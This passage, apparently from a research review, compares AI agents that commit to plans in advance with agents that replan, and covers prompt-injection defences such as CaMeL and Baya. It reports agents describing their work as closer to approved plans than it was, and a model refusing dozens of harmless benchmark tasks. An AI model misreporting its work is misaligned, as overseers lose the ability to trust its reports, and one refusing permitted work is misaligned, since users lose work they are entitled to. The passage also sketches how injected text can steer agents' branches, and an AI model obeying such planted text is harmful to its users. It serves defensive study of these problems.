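This matters most for SWE-bench, where the fixed mode did best. In the one run for which the researchers published these figures, DeepSeek completed an average of only 1.4 of the 4.8 steps in its fixed plans and finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks, yet it fixed about 37% of the bugs. Qwen also finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks and fixed 30% of the bugs. The agents fixed nearly all of these bugs without finishing the plan, so the results can't show that following a plan to the end helps.

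The researchers had also blocked the agents from running tests on SWE-bench. For a programmer, a failed test is one of the best reasons to change a plan, because it shows that the repair doesn't work. An agent that can only read and edit code learns much less from its actions, so it has less to gain from revising its plan. If the agents had been able to run tests, the revising mode might well have come out ahead.

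The researchers also set different limits on plan length, asking for up to eight steps in the fixed mode and up to five in the revising mode. On ALFWorld, the fixed plans averaged about six steps and the revised plans about four. The two modes divided their actions differently, but both had the same limit on actions, so neither could gain by taking more.

### Can a model tell when to commit?

If some tasks suit a fixed plan and others don't, an agent could lose less by deciding for each task whether to use one. Oota and colleagues tested this by asking each model to pick one of the four modes after reading the task. They compared its success with what it would have achieved using the modes equally often but assigning them to tasks at random. The models' choices scored between 2.5 points below and 0.9 points above random assignment, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

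It is also unclear how much DeepSeek could have gained by matching modes to tasks. Picking the best mode for each ALFWorld task with hindsight would have completed 95% of them, but that figure counts a success in any of four attempts. When the researchers ran a single mode, the one that tries several plans, three times on every task, at least one run succeeded on 98%. Most of the apparent benefit could therefore come from having more attempts.

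ALFWorld and SWE-bench gave quite different results, so some tasks suit a fixed plan better than others. But these experiments offer little evidence that a model can tell from reading a single task whether committing to a plan is safe.

### Plans that the agent only reads

The same researchers also put plans in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. On three of the benchmarks, most of these runs departed from the declared order. On WebArena, 42–68% kept to it. Agents were especially likely to depart from plans with several levels of subtasks.

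These plans made little difference to success. The agents with a plan did better than plain ReAct in 6 of the 12 pairs and worse in the other 6, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.4.

Still, a plan in the prompt can hurt performance. In the coding experiments by Liu and colleagues, agents fixed more bugs with a standard plan but performed worse with a poor plan than with none. Without a plan, they fell back on habits from training, which were often incomplete but apparently worked better than a poor plan.

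Having a reviewer reject poor plans might not prevent this, because plan scores only weakly predicted success in ALFWorld. Oota and colleagues had another language model score each plan from 0 to 3, based only on the goal, the available tools and the plan itself. The correlation between score and success was never above 0.18, so the scores explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. In the fixed mode, where the plan should matter most, the correlation was never above 0.10.

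This is a poor result for advance review, but not a decisive one. Most plans scored well, averaging over 2.4 out of 3 in the fixed mode, and scores that similar can't predict much. The executor could also ignore a bad step. A person who knows the kitchen might notice errors that a judge with only the written plan couldn't.

Agents' own reports may not show where they departed from their plans. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps in their stated plans, and this had no effect on whether a person later intervened. When agents departed from a plan, they tended to report the work as closer to the plan than it had been. Lucy Suchman argued that people reconstruct an orderly plan after acting, and these agents did something similar in their reports. A manager who wants to know whether an agent kept to an approved plan should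 check the log of its actions rather than its summary.

### Hard tasks on the web

In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that agents without plans couldn't do. To identify these tasks, the researchers had a reactive agent attempt each of 381 WebArena tasks 25 times, five times with each of five models. The agent failed every time on 158 tasks, which they called hard.

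They then gave agents plans for these tasks. In the fixed version, a planner saw the goal and a screenshot of the first page and wrote a list of subgoals. An executor received the list in its prompt and could take up to 30 actions. In the other version, a single agent rewrote the plan before every action. Each version attempted each task five times.

The researchers reported the achievement rate, which is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and consistency, which is the share of attempts at those solved tasks that succeeded. Multiplying the two gives the success rate per attempt across all tasks. For Gemini with a rewritten plan, this is 9.5% × 39% = 3.7%.

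| Model | Plan | Solved at least once | Consistency | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fixed | 5.1% (8 tasks) | 42% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Rewritten | 5.1% (8 tasks) | 42% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Fixed | 2.5% (4 tasks) | 85% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Rewritten | 5.1% (8 tasks) | 55% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed | 5.7% (9 tasks) | 53% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rewritten | 9.5% (15 tasks) | 39% | 3.7% |

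Agents with rewritten plans solved more tasks than agents with fixed plans with Qwen and Gemini, and the same number with GPT-4.1 mini. Agents with fixed plans were at least as consistent. In total, agents succeeded in about 68 of 2,370 attempts with rewritten plans and about 58 with fixed plans. That difference is too small to show which approach is better.

Zambrano and colleagues count consistency as an advantage of fixed plans, but an agent's consistency can fall because it solves more tasks. With a fixed plan, Qwen solved four tasks at least once and succeeded in 17 of its 20 attempts at them. With a rewritten plan, it solved eight and succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts. Those 22 successes could include 17 on the original four tasks and five on the other four, in which case rewriting the plan let Qwen solve more tasks without succeeding less often on the original four. The fixed-plan executor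 also always chose its most likely action, which makes repeated attempts more alike.

An agent that rewrites its plan after every action has many chances to misjudge its own progress, as two of the failures show. In one task, the agent had to reduce a product's price by 10%. It entered the right price but, instead of saving it, kept reducing it further until it ran out of steps. In another, the agent had to find a walking time on a map. It assumed it had clicked "Go" when it hadn't, then waited for results that never came.

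The format of the plan mattered about as much as whether it was fixed. For each model, at least one fixed plan in another format, such as a short narrative or an unordered checklist, had a higher success rate than rewriting a step list. Gemini's success rate with a narrative plan was 5.6%. But this comparison favours fixed plans because it picks the best of several formats after the scores are known. A checklist is also less of a commitment, because the executor still decides the order.

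We also can't use these tasks to compare fixed plans with reactive agents. The researchers chose the tasks because a reactive agent had failed at them, so its score was bound to be zero. They attribute every success to planning, but some might have come just from trying again. The number of tasks that counted as hard fell from 188 after one run of each model to 158 after five, and it was still falling.

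### Planning in advance across WebArena

Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, avoided this selection by using all 812 WebArena tasks. They compared two GPT-4o mini agents, one that worked step by step and one that wrote a full plan first. The step-by-step agent succeeded on 38.41% of tasks and the full-plan agent on 36.29%, a difference of about 2 percentage points.

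These overall figures may be unreliable, because they are higher than every success rate for the separate websites in the same table. The highest of those is 13%, for the full-plan agent on map tasks. An overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every part of the benchmark, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or measure something else. The overall figures are also surprisingly high for this model, since the reactive agent that Zambrano and colleagues built on GPT-4o mini averaged 17.9% on its 381 WebArena tasks.

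The full-plan agent wasn't strictly committed to its plan either. The plan was in its prompt at every step, with an instruction to follow it but "always adapt to new information". If the 2-point difference is real, it measures the effect of writing a detailed plan and keeping it in the prompt, not the effect of having to follow it.

The records of individual runs may be more informative than the totals. Shahnovsky and Dror completed 794 of the tasks themselves and compared their steps with the agents'. The step-by-step agent matched 82% of the human steps, and the full-plan agent matched 58%. The full-plan agent averaged 20 steps, compared with 15 for the step-by-step agent and 8 for the humans.

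One task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The full-plan agent listed steps to enter the two universities and click "Go", but no step to select walking directions. A person looking at the page would see that the map isn't set to walking and change it. The planner had seen only the starting page and apparently assumed that the map would show every way of travelling at once. Because of this small omission, an executor that followed the list exactly would get the wrong walking time.

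### What else differed between the agents

The four main comparisons all changed something besides commitment, and all of them let the executor adapt.

| Comparison | What the plan specified | The executor's freedom | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdogan and colleagues | Broad steps | Chose every action | Extra training data for the planner that rewrote plans |
| Oota and colleagues | Ordered steps | Could ignore a step on ALFWorld and SWE-bench | Different instructions and plan lengths |
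| Zambrano and colleagues | Subgoals in the prompt | Chose every action | Separate planner and executor against a single agent |
| Shahnovsky and Dror | Detailed actions in the prompt | Had instructions to adapt | Success rates that don't agree with each other |

Computing budgets also differed. In Oota and colleagues' experiment, the mode that tries several plans averaged more than three attempts per task. It completed 92% of ALFWorld tasks with DeepSeek, compared with 53% for a ReAct agent that made three attempts and used the same kind of judge to pick one. More attempts therefore don't explain its whole advantage, but they make its score a poor measure of what planning alone can do. Even limiting actions doesn't equalise computing, because a planner that revises after every step calls the model more often than one that plans once.

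The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and Zambrano and colleagues used models from the first half of 2025. Oota and colleagues used recent models, but compact ones that are cheap to run. A stronger model could lose less from a fixed plan because it can predict more in advance, or lose more because it would have made better use of what it observed. The experience with Agentless suggests the second for software repair, but there the tools changed along with the freedom to choose steps.

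In all four comparisons, the surrounding software let the executor take actions that weren't in the plan. The measured losses, from zero to about 15 points, therefore apply to agents that could still open another cupboard or click a button the planner had forgotten. An agent restricted to its plan is likely to lose more on tasks like ALFWorld's, where the planner must guess, although it also can't abandon a good plan by mistake.

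## What is lost when the whole program is fixed before the agent sees any data?

The strictest fixed plans come from research on prompt injection, because an agent that can depart from its plan gives an attacker something to exploit. Most of these designs follow a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. One writes the plan and never sees outside data, while the other reads that data but has no tools. Text planted in an email can mislead the model that reads it but never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

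CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, turns this pattern into a working agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. Its planner writes a Python program, which for the caterer's invoice might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="caterer")
invoice = open_attachment(email)
amount  = reader("What is the total?", invoice)
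account = reader("What is the account number?", invoice)
make_payment(account, amount)
if reader("Does she ask how many guests are coming?", email):
    reply(email, guest_count("Friday lunch"))
```

The planner writes the whole program from the manager's request and the tool descriptions. An interpreter then runs the program line by line. When the interpreter reaches `reader`, it gives the text and the question to the second model and stores the answer, which the planner never sees, in a variable.

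The interpreter also tracks where each value came from, so it can enforce rules such as never emailing private data to someone who isn't entitled to read it. These rules can also block legitimate actions, but Peters-Gill and colleagues left them out of their experiments. Their results therefore show the effect of the fixed program without the rules.

A program also has to handle results that its writer hasn't seen. A reactive agent can read the calendar tool's output and find the guest count in it. CaMeL's planner needs the output format beforehand, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to every description, as CaMeL's developers had done.

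### The loss depends on the model

CaMeL's first results suggested that fixing the program in advance reduces capability only slightly. On AgentDojo, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). In a later test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL's published code completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, while the researchers' own defence, which keeps the reactive loop, completed 59. They had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, which may account for some of the gap.

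The choice of model probably also matters. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on two benchmarks in which a coordinating agent assigns jobs to specialist agents. AssetOpsBench covers industrial equipment, with tasks such as listing which of a cooling unit's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. MultiAgentDojo uses AgentDojo's tasks but divides the tools among two to four specialists.

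In a team like this, fixing each agent's program separately doesn't fix the whole plan. The coordinator may copy text from a web page into a specialist's instructions, so the specialist writes its program after seeing outside data. The researchers' stricter version, multi-CaMeL, passes such text through a separate channel that the specialist's planner can't read. The table compares multi-CaMeL with ordinary agents that can add actions as they go.

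| Model | AssetOpsBench, no fixed program | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no fixed program | MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

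GPT-5.5 lost 8 percentage points on the first benchmark and 21 on the second, while the older GPT-4.1 lost 33 and 54. Flash-Lite also lost 21 points on MultiAgentDojo, but that was three-quarters of its few successes.

The performance loss tends to shrink as models improve, but not steadily. On AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 lost more than twice as much as GPT-5.5. It refused 52 harmless tasks on MultiAgentDojo, so its results there cover only the other 45. The researchers suspect it associated the benchmark with attacks. If its refusals count as failures, its success rate falls from 69% to 53% with multi-CaMeL.

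Most of the loss on AssetOpsBench came from fixing each agent's program separately, which lowered success by an average of 21.6 points. Keeping outside text away from the specialists' planners lowered it by another 3.2 points.

In software repair, the fixed phases of Agentless seemed to hold models back more as they improved. People had designed those phases, so a better model still had to follow them, whereas CaMeL's model writes its own program and a better model can write a better one. This may explain why the two trends are opposite, though five models from three companies are weak evidence for any trend.

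Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures to committing to a program before seeing data. Sometimes only a tool's result showed that another action was needed, and the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The coordinator's program, written before that answer arrived, continued as if the data were correct.

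Unlike multi-CaMeL, the original CaMeL could try again after a program failed, so its 77% on AgentDojo is not strictly a score for programs that had to work the first time.

### Planning clicks without seeing the screen

Each tool in AgentDojo has a name and a fixed function, but an agent that operates a desktop computer has only mouse and keyboard actions. The same click might log in, delete a file or do nothing, depending on what is on the screen. The planner has no information about which windows are open when the task begins.

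Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to this setting and tested it on OSWorld, again without rules about where data may go. Their planner writes programs in a pattern called observe-verify-act. If the task is to find this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the program might begin like this:

1. **Observe.** A second model looks at a screenshot and describes what is open.
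2. **Verify.** A model compares that description with a hypothesis the planner wrote in advance, such as "a browser is showing a weather website", and answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** If the answer is OK, the interpreter asks for the position of the site's search box and clicks there. If it isn't, the program moves on to the next hypothesis, perhaps that the computer is showing an empty desktop, and opens a browser.

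After each click, the software checks whether the screen changed, so the program can try something else if it didn't. Many of these routines recur across tasks, and the researchers put advice about them in the planner's standing instructions. To dismiss a cookie notice, one program has four descriptions of the button and two ways of searching for each. It repeats the routine after loading search results.

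Programs written this way are long. The table gives averages per program, including a version of the OSWorld planner without the observe-verify-act instructions.

| | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic instructions | OSWorld, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on what a model reads | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

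On AgentDojo, the planner can list the possible cases in advance, and nearly 80% of the branches depend only on the program's own values, such as how many times a loop has run. When the agent operates a screen, almost every action can fail in a way that needs its own fallback. The planner therefore writes about one branch for each tool call, and roughly half of the calls never run in a given attempt.

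With the extra branches, observe-verify-act programs solved 25 of 60 tasks at the first attempt, while programs with basic instructions solved 4. The basic programs completed only short jobs, such as changing a font size. However, the researchers developed the method by studying programs that had succeeded on OSWorld and refined the instructions using its tasks, so the same planner may do worse with software it wasn't tuned for.

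Long programs are also harder to review, which weakens one of the main reasons for having a fixed plan. A manager can check a list of four steps in a few seconds, but a program with 40 branches takes much more effort, and much of it will never run. Planted data can still influence which prewritten branches the agent follows.

### Five attempts against one

Foerster and colleagues report that fixed programs retained up to 57% of the performance of larger models, a figure that comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first ran Claude once as a reactive agent on the 339 OSWorld tasks that the benchmark can check automatically, and it solved 109. They then ran fixed programs on those 109 tasks, with Claude reading the screen and up to five attempts per task.

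| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved at least once | Share of the 109 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 28% |
| 2 | 46 | 42% |
| 3 | 57 | 52% |
| 4 | 61 | 56% |
| 5 | 62 | 57% |

With one attempt each, the fixed programs retained 28% of Claude's successes, half the reported share.

But 28% probably makes the loss look too large. The researchers selected tasks that the reactive agent had just solved, so its score on them was 100% by definition. This excluded any tasks that the agent had failed but a fixed program could have solved.

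Results for UI-TARS, a small open model that the researchers also tested on all 339 tasks, show how much this selection can matter. As a reactive agent, UI-TARS solved 60 tasks. Fixed programs solved 25 of those 60 (42%) at the first attempt. Across all 339 tasks, they solved 51, or 85% as many as the reactive agent. Nobody ran Claude's fixed programs on the full set, so we don't know how far its 28% would rise.

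The paper presents the UI-TARS result as an improvement of up to 19%, from a 24.4% success rate for the reactive agent to 29.0% for the fixed programs. But the fixed programs were allowed three attempts and the reactive agent only one. Both rates also include 30 tasks that OSWorld can't check and automatically counts as successes. With one attempt each on the checkable tasks, the fixed programs did 2.7 points worse than the reactive agent, succeeding 15.0% of the time rather than 17.7%.

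These comparisons don't hold the model constant either. GPT-5 appears to have written the programs, while Claude or UI-TARS only read the screen. The choice of screen reader made little difference. On the same 60 tasks, programs solved 39 within five attempts with UI-TARS and 41 with Claude. UI-TARS solved slightly fewer tasks at the first attempt with a much stronger model planning for it than it did alone, so the effect of commitment by itself could be larger than 2.7 points.

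The reactive agents also had to stop after 15 steps. Under that limit Claude scored 38%, counting the 30 automatic successes, compared with a published score of 58% with 50 steps. The comparison therefore excludes tasks that Claude could solve only with more steps, and those may be the hardest to plan in advance.

Foerster and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks depend less on reacting in real time than researchers had thought, and that fixed programs should improve as models reason better. The first claim has some support, since programs written without seeing the screen solved 51 tasks at the first attempt. But much of the reported success comes from later attempts. In a test of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5's programs solved 12 within five attempts, Grok-4's solved 10 and the others solved 4 to 6. GPT-5's lead came from its later attempts, since its first programs solved 3 tasks,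 while Grok-4's and Gemini 3 Pro's solved 5 each. Gemini tended to write much the same program each time, so its later attempts added little.

Running a task five times is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and undo the damage from the rest. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, avoid this problem by having the planner write five programs and merge them into one before anything runs. A second attempt then becomes another branch, which helps only if the program can detect that its first approach has failed and if that failure hasn't done lasting harm.

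Longer tasks would need even larger programs, but there is little data on how much capability agents would lose if these were fixed in advance. The models whose behaviour *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) analysed completed only 5–14% of its 108 long tasks, even though they could react to each result.

### Turning websites into documented tools

Web agents usually face the same difficulty as desktop agents. Piet and colleagues point out that an agent in a browser sees only the actions on the current page, and later ones appear after it acts. They argue that this interface, rather than the models' ability, is the main barrier to fixed programs on the web. If a site offered named operations with documented inputs and effects, such as "add this product to the basket", a planner could write the whole program in advance.

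Several of the same researchers tested this idea with Baya, the agent they describe in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. They used four of WebArena's sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, the code-hosting site GitLab and a discussion forum. First, they built an interface for each site by hand, which took more than collecting existing documentation:

- **Missing operations.** The forum's own programming interface has 16 operations, enough for only a third of its tasks. Replying to a post isn't among them. The researchers filled such gaps with scripts that operate the site through a browser behind the scenes.
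- **Unwritten rules.** The shop's documentation describes product options as optional, but adding a shirt to the basket fails unless the request includes a size and colour.
- **Inconsistent formats.** The shop and its administration pages run on the same software but represent variants of a product differently.

Once the interfaces exist, Baya handles each request in two phases. A coding agent with no access to the live site searches the catalogue of operations, writes a Python program and tests it on made-up responses. A separate engine then runs the program on the site. A program may call a language model to interpret text, as CaMeL's programs do, but only 11 of 627 did. The rest used ordinary code to sort, count and match what they retrieved.

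The researchers compared Baya with two reactive agents on 581 tasks, using three models. Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks on average. A reactive agent with only a browser completed 55.1%, and one that could also use the same documented interfaces as Baya completed 66.7%. The interfaces therefore improved the reactive agent's result by 11.6 percentage points, and Baya's was another 11.1 points higher.

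Writing a full program can help, as it did in a task to find how many orders a customer had completed over four months and what they had cost. The reactive agent filtered the orders by date and status but not by customer, so it reported someone else's spending. Baya's program included all three conditions, and its tests checked the query before the program ran.

### What Baya's lead depends on

Results differ greatly between sites and models, which the average doesn't show. Each cell in the table gives Baya's success rate, then that of the reactive agent with the same interfaces. The last row combines the three sites other than the forum.

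| Site | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 93% / 77% | 85% / 75% | 72% / 72% |
| Shop | 71% / 50% | 74% / 71% | 62% / 69% |
| Shop administration | 81% / 65% | 71% / 86% | 79% / 89% |
| Forum | 84% / 39% | 87% / 42% | 83% / 43% |
| All except the forum | 81% / 64% | 77% / 77% | 71% / 76% |

The reactive agent won three of the twelve comparisons, two on shop administration (with Gemini and GPT) and one on the shop (with GPT). The researchers explain that some jobs are easier to do on the web page than through the documented operations. To repeat an earlier order, an agent in a browser can open the order history and click "Reorder". Baya's program has to look up the customer, find the order and the right item, create a basket, add the item, supply the addresses and submit the order, and it can fail at any of these steps.

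With Gemini and GPT, Baya's overall lead comes entirely from the forum. On the other three sites together, it matched the reactive agent with Gemini and did about 6 points worse with GPT. The reactive agents completed only about 40% of the forum tasks whichever model they used, and it's unclear why. In a separate security test on the same forum software, the reactive agent with Claude completed 92% of users' ordinary tasks and Baya completed 61%. That test repeats a few user requests many times, so it is weak evidence about tasks in general, but it shows that Baya's advantage on the forum isn't consistent.

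Baya's plans aren't completely fixed either. If a program fails on the live site, the planner receives a restricted error message and may rewrite the program up to three times. For example, if a program fails because the documentation lists a quantity as optional but the site requires it, the planner can add the missing value. Error messages may name an invalid field or report a failed login, but they can't include any of the site's content, such as a product description or a user's post.

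This is replanning on failure, and the planner receives very little information. The 77.8% therefore includes tasks that Baya completed only after a rewrite, so its first programs presumably had a lower success rate.

Baya also used more computing than the reactive agent with the same interfaces. It cost an average of $0.70 per task instead of $0.34 and took 327 seconds instead of 87, not counting the work of building the interfaces. Its planner worked inside commercial coding tools and could spend up to 15 minutes on each version of a program, while the reactive agent called the model directly and had to stop after 30 steps. Some of Baya's lead may come from this extra time for reasoning and testing. If many users make similar requests, Baya could lower its cost per task by saving and reusing programs.

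The language the plan was written in made a surprisingly large difference. An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans in JSON, a structured data format, listing the operations, their order and how the result of one fed into the next. It had a restricted set of commands for filtering, repetition and conditions. With Claude, switching to Python raised success by 28 points on shop administration tasks, 22 on shop tasks, 10 on GitLab tasks and 2 on forum tasks. The shop tasks often require a program to go through many pages of records and rank or combine what it finds, which is awkward to express with the restricted commands.

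On average across the three models, the JSON version completed 59% of tasks, about 8 points fewer than the reactive agent with the same interfaces. The Python version completed 11 points more. An experimenter who tested only the JSON version would have concluded that fixed plans substantially reduce capability on these tasks. But the Python version also used almost seven times as many tokens, so the change of language may not explain the whole improvement.

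### What documentation can and can't replace

A reactive agent can find out what a button does by clicking it, but a planner that commits in advance must already know or write a branch for each possibility. Documentation can supply what the planner would otherwise need to observe, which probably explains much of the contrast between OSWorld and Baya's websites. On OSWorld, GPT-5 needed about 40 branches to handle what might be on the screen, while Baya's program for changing a forum user's biography needs one operation and a check that it worked. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and only Baya could repair its programs after an error.

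Someone also has to supply the documentation. Baya's developers prepared four sites by hand and left out the 31 WebArena tasks that involve more than one site. On the open web, an agent would need an interface for every site it might visit, and redesigning a site could break its interface. The developers recommend reactive agents for sites that change often, for open-ended exploration and for work that spans many sites.

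Even complete documentation describes only what the tools do, not the data they will return. AgentDojo's tools are well documented once the return formats are added, yet GPT-5.5 still lost 21 points on those tasks when Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed its programs in advance. Baya's test on WebArena was easier in this respect, since Piet and colleagues judged that no WebArena task requires actions that are specified in what the agent reads. Baya's developers say their design can't handle a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says." A planner that knew every mailbox operation still couldn't write that program before reading the email.

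## Which tasks cannot be planned in advance?

Even a planner that hasn't read the caterer's email can write a complete plan for some requests about it. It depends on how much the request leaves for the email to settle. The office manager might have given the job in any of these ways:

| Kind of task | Request | What the planner doesn't know | Plan that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | "Pay the caterer €1,840 to her usual account and tell her 34 guests are coming." | Nothing it needs | A list of steps |
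| Partly specified | "Pay the invoice in the caterer's email. If she asks how many guests are coming, tell her." | The amount, the account number and whether she asks | A list with blanks and a branch |
| Data-dependent | "Pay the caterer's invoice and deal with anything she asks for." | Some of the actions | None until the agent has read the email |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* offers a formal test. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) takes the set *D* of everything the agent's mailbox, files and other data might contain. For each possibility *d*, ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) is the set of action sequences that would complete task *t*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

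```
⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅        (over every d in D)
```

Suppose the caterer either asks how many guests are coming or asks nothing. The sequence "pay, look up the guest count, include it in the reply" works in both cases, because telling her the number does no harm if she didn't ask. But if she might ask either to confirm Friday or to move the lunch to Monday, no single sequence works for both requests.

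More tasks count as data-dependent under this test than in the table, because the test compares only single sequences, without branches. One example task is to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. A branching plan can do that, so the task would count as partly specified in the table. Researchers who use different definitions therefore get different counts for the same benchmark.

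Data-dependent requests also differ in how much they limit the agent's actions. *Trident* (2026) contrasts a request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a particular buffet with "Do what Jane's email says." The buffet request at least specifies what the actions should be about. If the user asks only for whatever the email says, no rule can always distinguish the user's wishes from an attacker's.

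### Debugging

The caterer's email contains all her requests, so an agent can plan the rest of the job once it has read the email. Debugging is harder to plan because each result reveals only the next problem. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that must run a program's tests and fix the ones that fail. One failure log might point to an off-by-one error in a boundary check, and another to two parts of the program interfering with each other, which could mean restructuring both. Each repair changes what the next log contains, so the agent may have to replan many times.

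In another of their examples, a service crashes only when real customers use it. The agent learns while investigating that the evidence is in a particular error log, and it can't know which files to open or change until it has read that log.

It might seem that a short program could handle debugging after all:

```
while tests_fail():
    patch = model("Write a patch for this failure", log, code)
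    apply(patch)
```

The order of the calls is fixed, much like the phases of Agentless. But the model reads the log and then writes code that runs in the next round of tests, so the log can influence what the agent does almost as freely as in a reactive loop. Piet and colleagues point out that a program that may call other agents and execute their output can reproduce ReAct. The software they propose therefore lets a model return only data and does not run code generated during the run. This would presumably stop the loop above from testing its own patches.

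### The case for planning by default

In a position paper from May 2026, revised in October, Piet and colleagues argue that web agents should replan only when a task requires it. Their main concern is prompt injection, but a reactive agent also has to work out familiar routines from scratch each time, such as finding a product and checking out.

To estimate how many tasks require replanning, the researchers checked each WebArena task by hand, asking whether someone could write a program for it using only the user's request and the documentation of a complete, trustworthy interface to the site. One annotator labelled each site's tasks, then all six annotators reviewed the labels together until they agreed. No agent attempted the tasks. Nobody labelled a task independently of the first annotator, so the study did not measure how often two people would have disagreed.

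| What the task needs | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A program of ordinary code | 699 | 81% |
| A program that also calls a model to interpret text | 161 | 19% |
| Replanning | 0 | 0% |

Ordinary code was enough for 79–91% of tasks on five of the six WebArena sites, but for only 2 of the 23 tasks on the copy of Wikipedia, where the answers are in prose. The tasks total 860 rather than WebArena's usual 812, probably because tasks that span two sites count once for each.

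Both groups of programs can include partly specified tasks. Ordinary code can fill in a price from a labelled field. "Delete negative reviews" needs a model to judge each review, though the action that follows is always the same. The 19% may be slightly too high, because one task in this group refers to "Liberty Bell city", and a language-model planner could write "Philadelphia" into the program at the start.

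The result depends heavily on assuming that interfaces are complete. Baya's developers found that the forum's own interface supports only a third of its tasks. Even GitLab, which offers hundreds of documented operations, has none for generating the token that a user needs for a private news feed. For a small set of tools, the missing documentation may be easy to supply. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe adding return formats for CaMeL as a modest, one-time job. But Piet and colleagues expect interfaces for whole websites to be expensive to build and maintain.

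The labels also describe whether a suitable program exists, not whether a planner would write it. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants a project called "COVID location tracker", but the project's description doesn't include the word "tracker", so a search for that name finds nothing. A reactive agent would see the empty result and try "COVID location". A fixed program can do the same only if its planner allowed for the first search failing. This helps explain why Baya, with interfaces built for the purpose, completed 78% of the WebArena tasks it attempted even though all WebArena tasks are plannable in principle.

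### The case for replanning

Xiang and colleagues argued in March 2026 that agents often need to replan because their environments change. They imagine a request to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The planner writes a call to the service's usual address, but the service has moved, so the call returns an error. A useful agent would look up the new documentation, switch to the new address and adjust how it reads the results. An agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failed call and never finish.

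They accept that a branching plan could cover a few expected failures, but think listing all the relevant ones would often be infeasible. They add that planted data can still affect which branch the agent takes.

The two papers seem to contradict each other, but their examples show where they actually differ:

| Example | Source | Could a program written beforehand do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a shop's negative reviews | Piet and colleagues | Yes, if a model classifies each review |
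| Pay the bill in an email | Xiang and colleagues | Yes, with blanks for the amount and recipient |
| Find the COVID project | Piet and colleagues | Only if the planner included a broader search |
| Plot sales after the billing service has moved | Xiang and colleagues | Only if the planner had current documentation |
| Complete every action item in the user's emails | Piet and colleagues | No |
| Fix failing tests | Xiang and colleagues | No, unless a model may write code that the program then runs |

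The bill example doesn't support the case for replanning, since the agent knows from the start that it must read the email and pay. Xiang and colleagues use it to make a point about security rules. CaMeL's rule that money may go only to a recipient named in the user's request would block this payment even though the plan is sound.

The billing service example is less clear-cut, because with current documentation the planner would have used the new address and the plan would have worked. Assuming complete interfaces therefore removes the problem in theory, but real documentation goes out of date. An agent with a fixed plan could also stop and report the error so that someone could correct the documentation and start again. That may be acceptable for a sales chart, but less so if the agent is halfway through a job that it can't safely repeat.

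A planner cannot learn from any documentation what a failure log or a stranger's email will contain. Piet and colleagues agree that an agent must replan when its task is to carry out whatever requests it finds in emails. The disagreement is about how common such tasks are.

Researchers draw different conclusions from the scarcity of replanning tasks in benchmarks. Piet and colleagues take the absence of such tasks in WebArena as a sign that fixed programs can support a broad range of web use. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning, and take this as a sign that the benchmark is too simple. *Kaer* (2026) makes the same criticism of WebArena, whose developers didn't design its tasks to require replanning. Neither benchmark is a sample of what people ask agents to do, so neither count can show how often real tasks need replanning. Piet and colleagues write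 about web agents, whereas Xiang and colleagues write about general-purpose agents and exclude those with predefined workflows.

### Tasks that all require a change of plan

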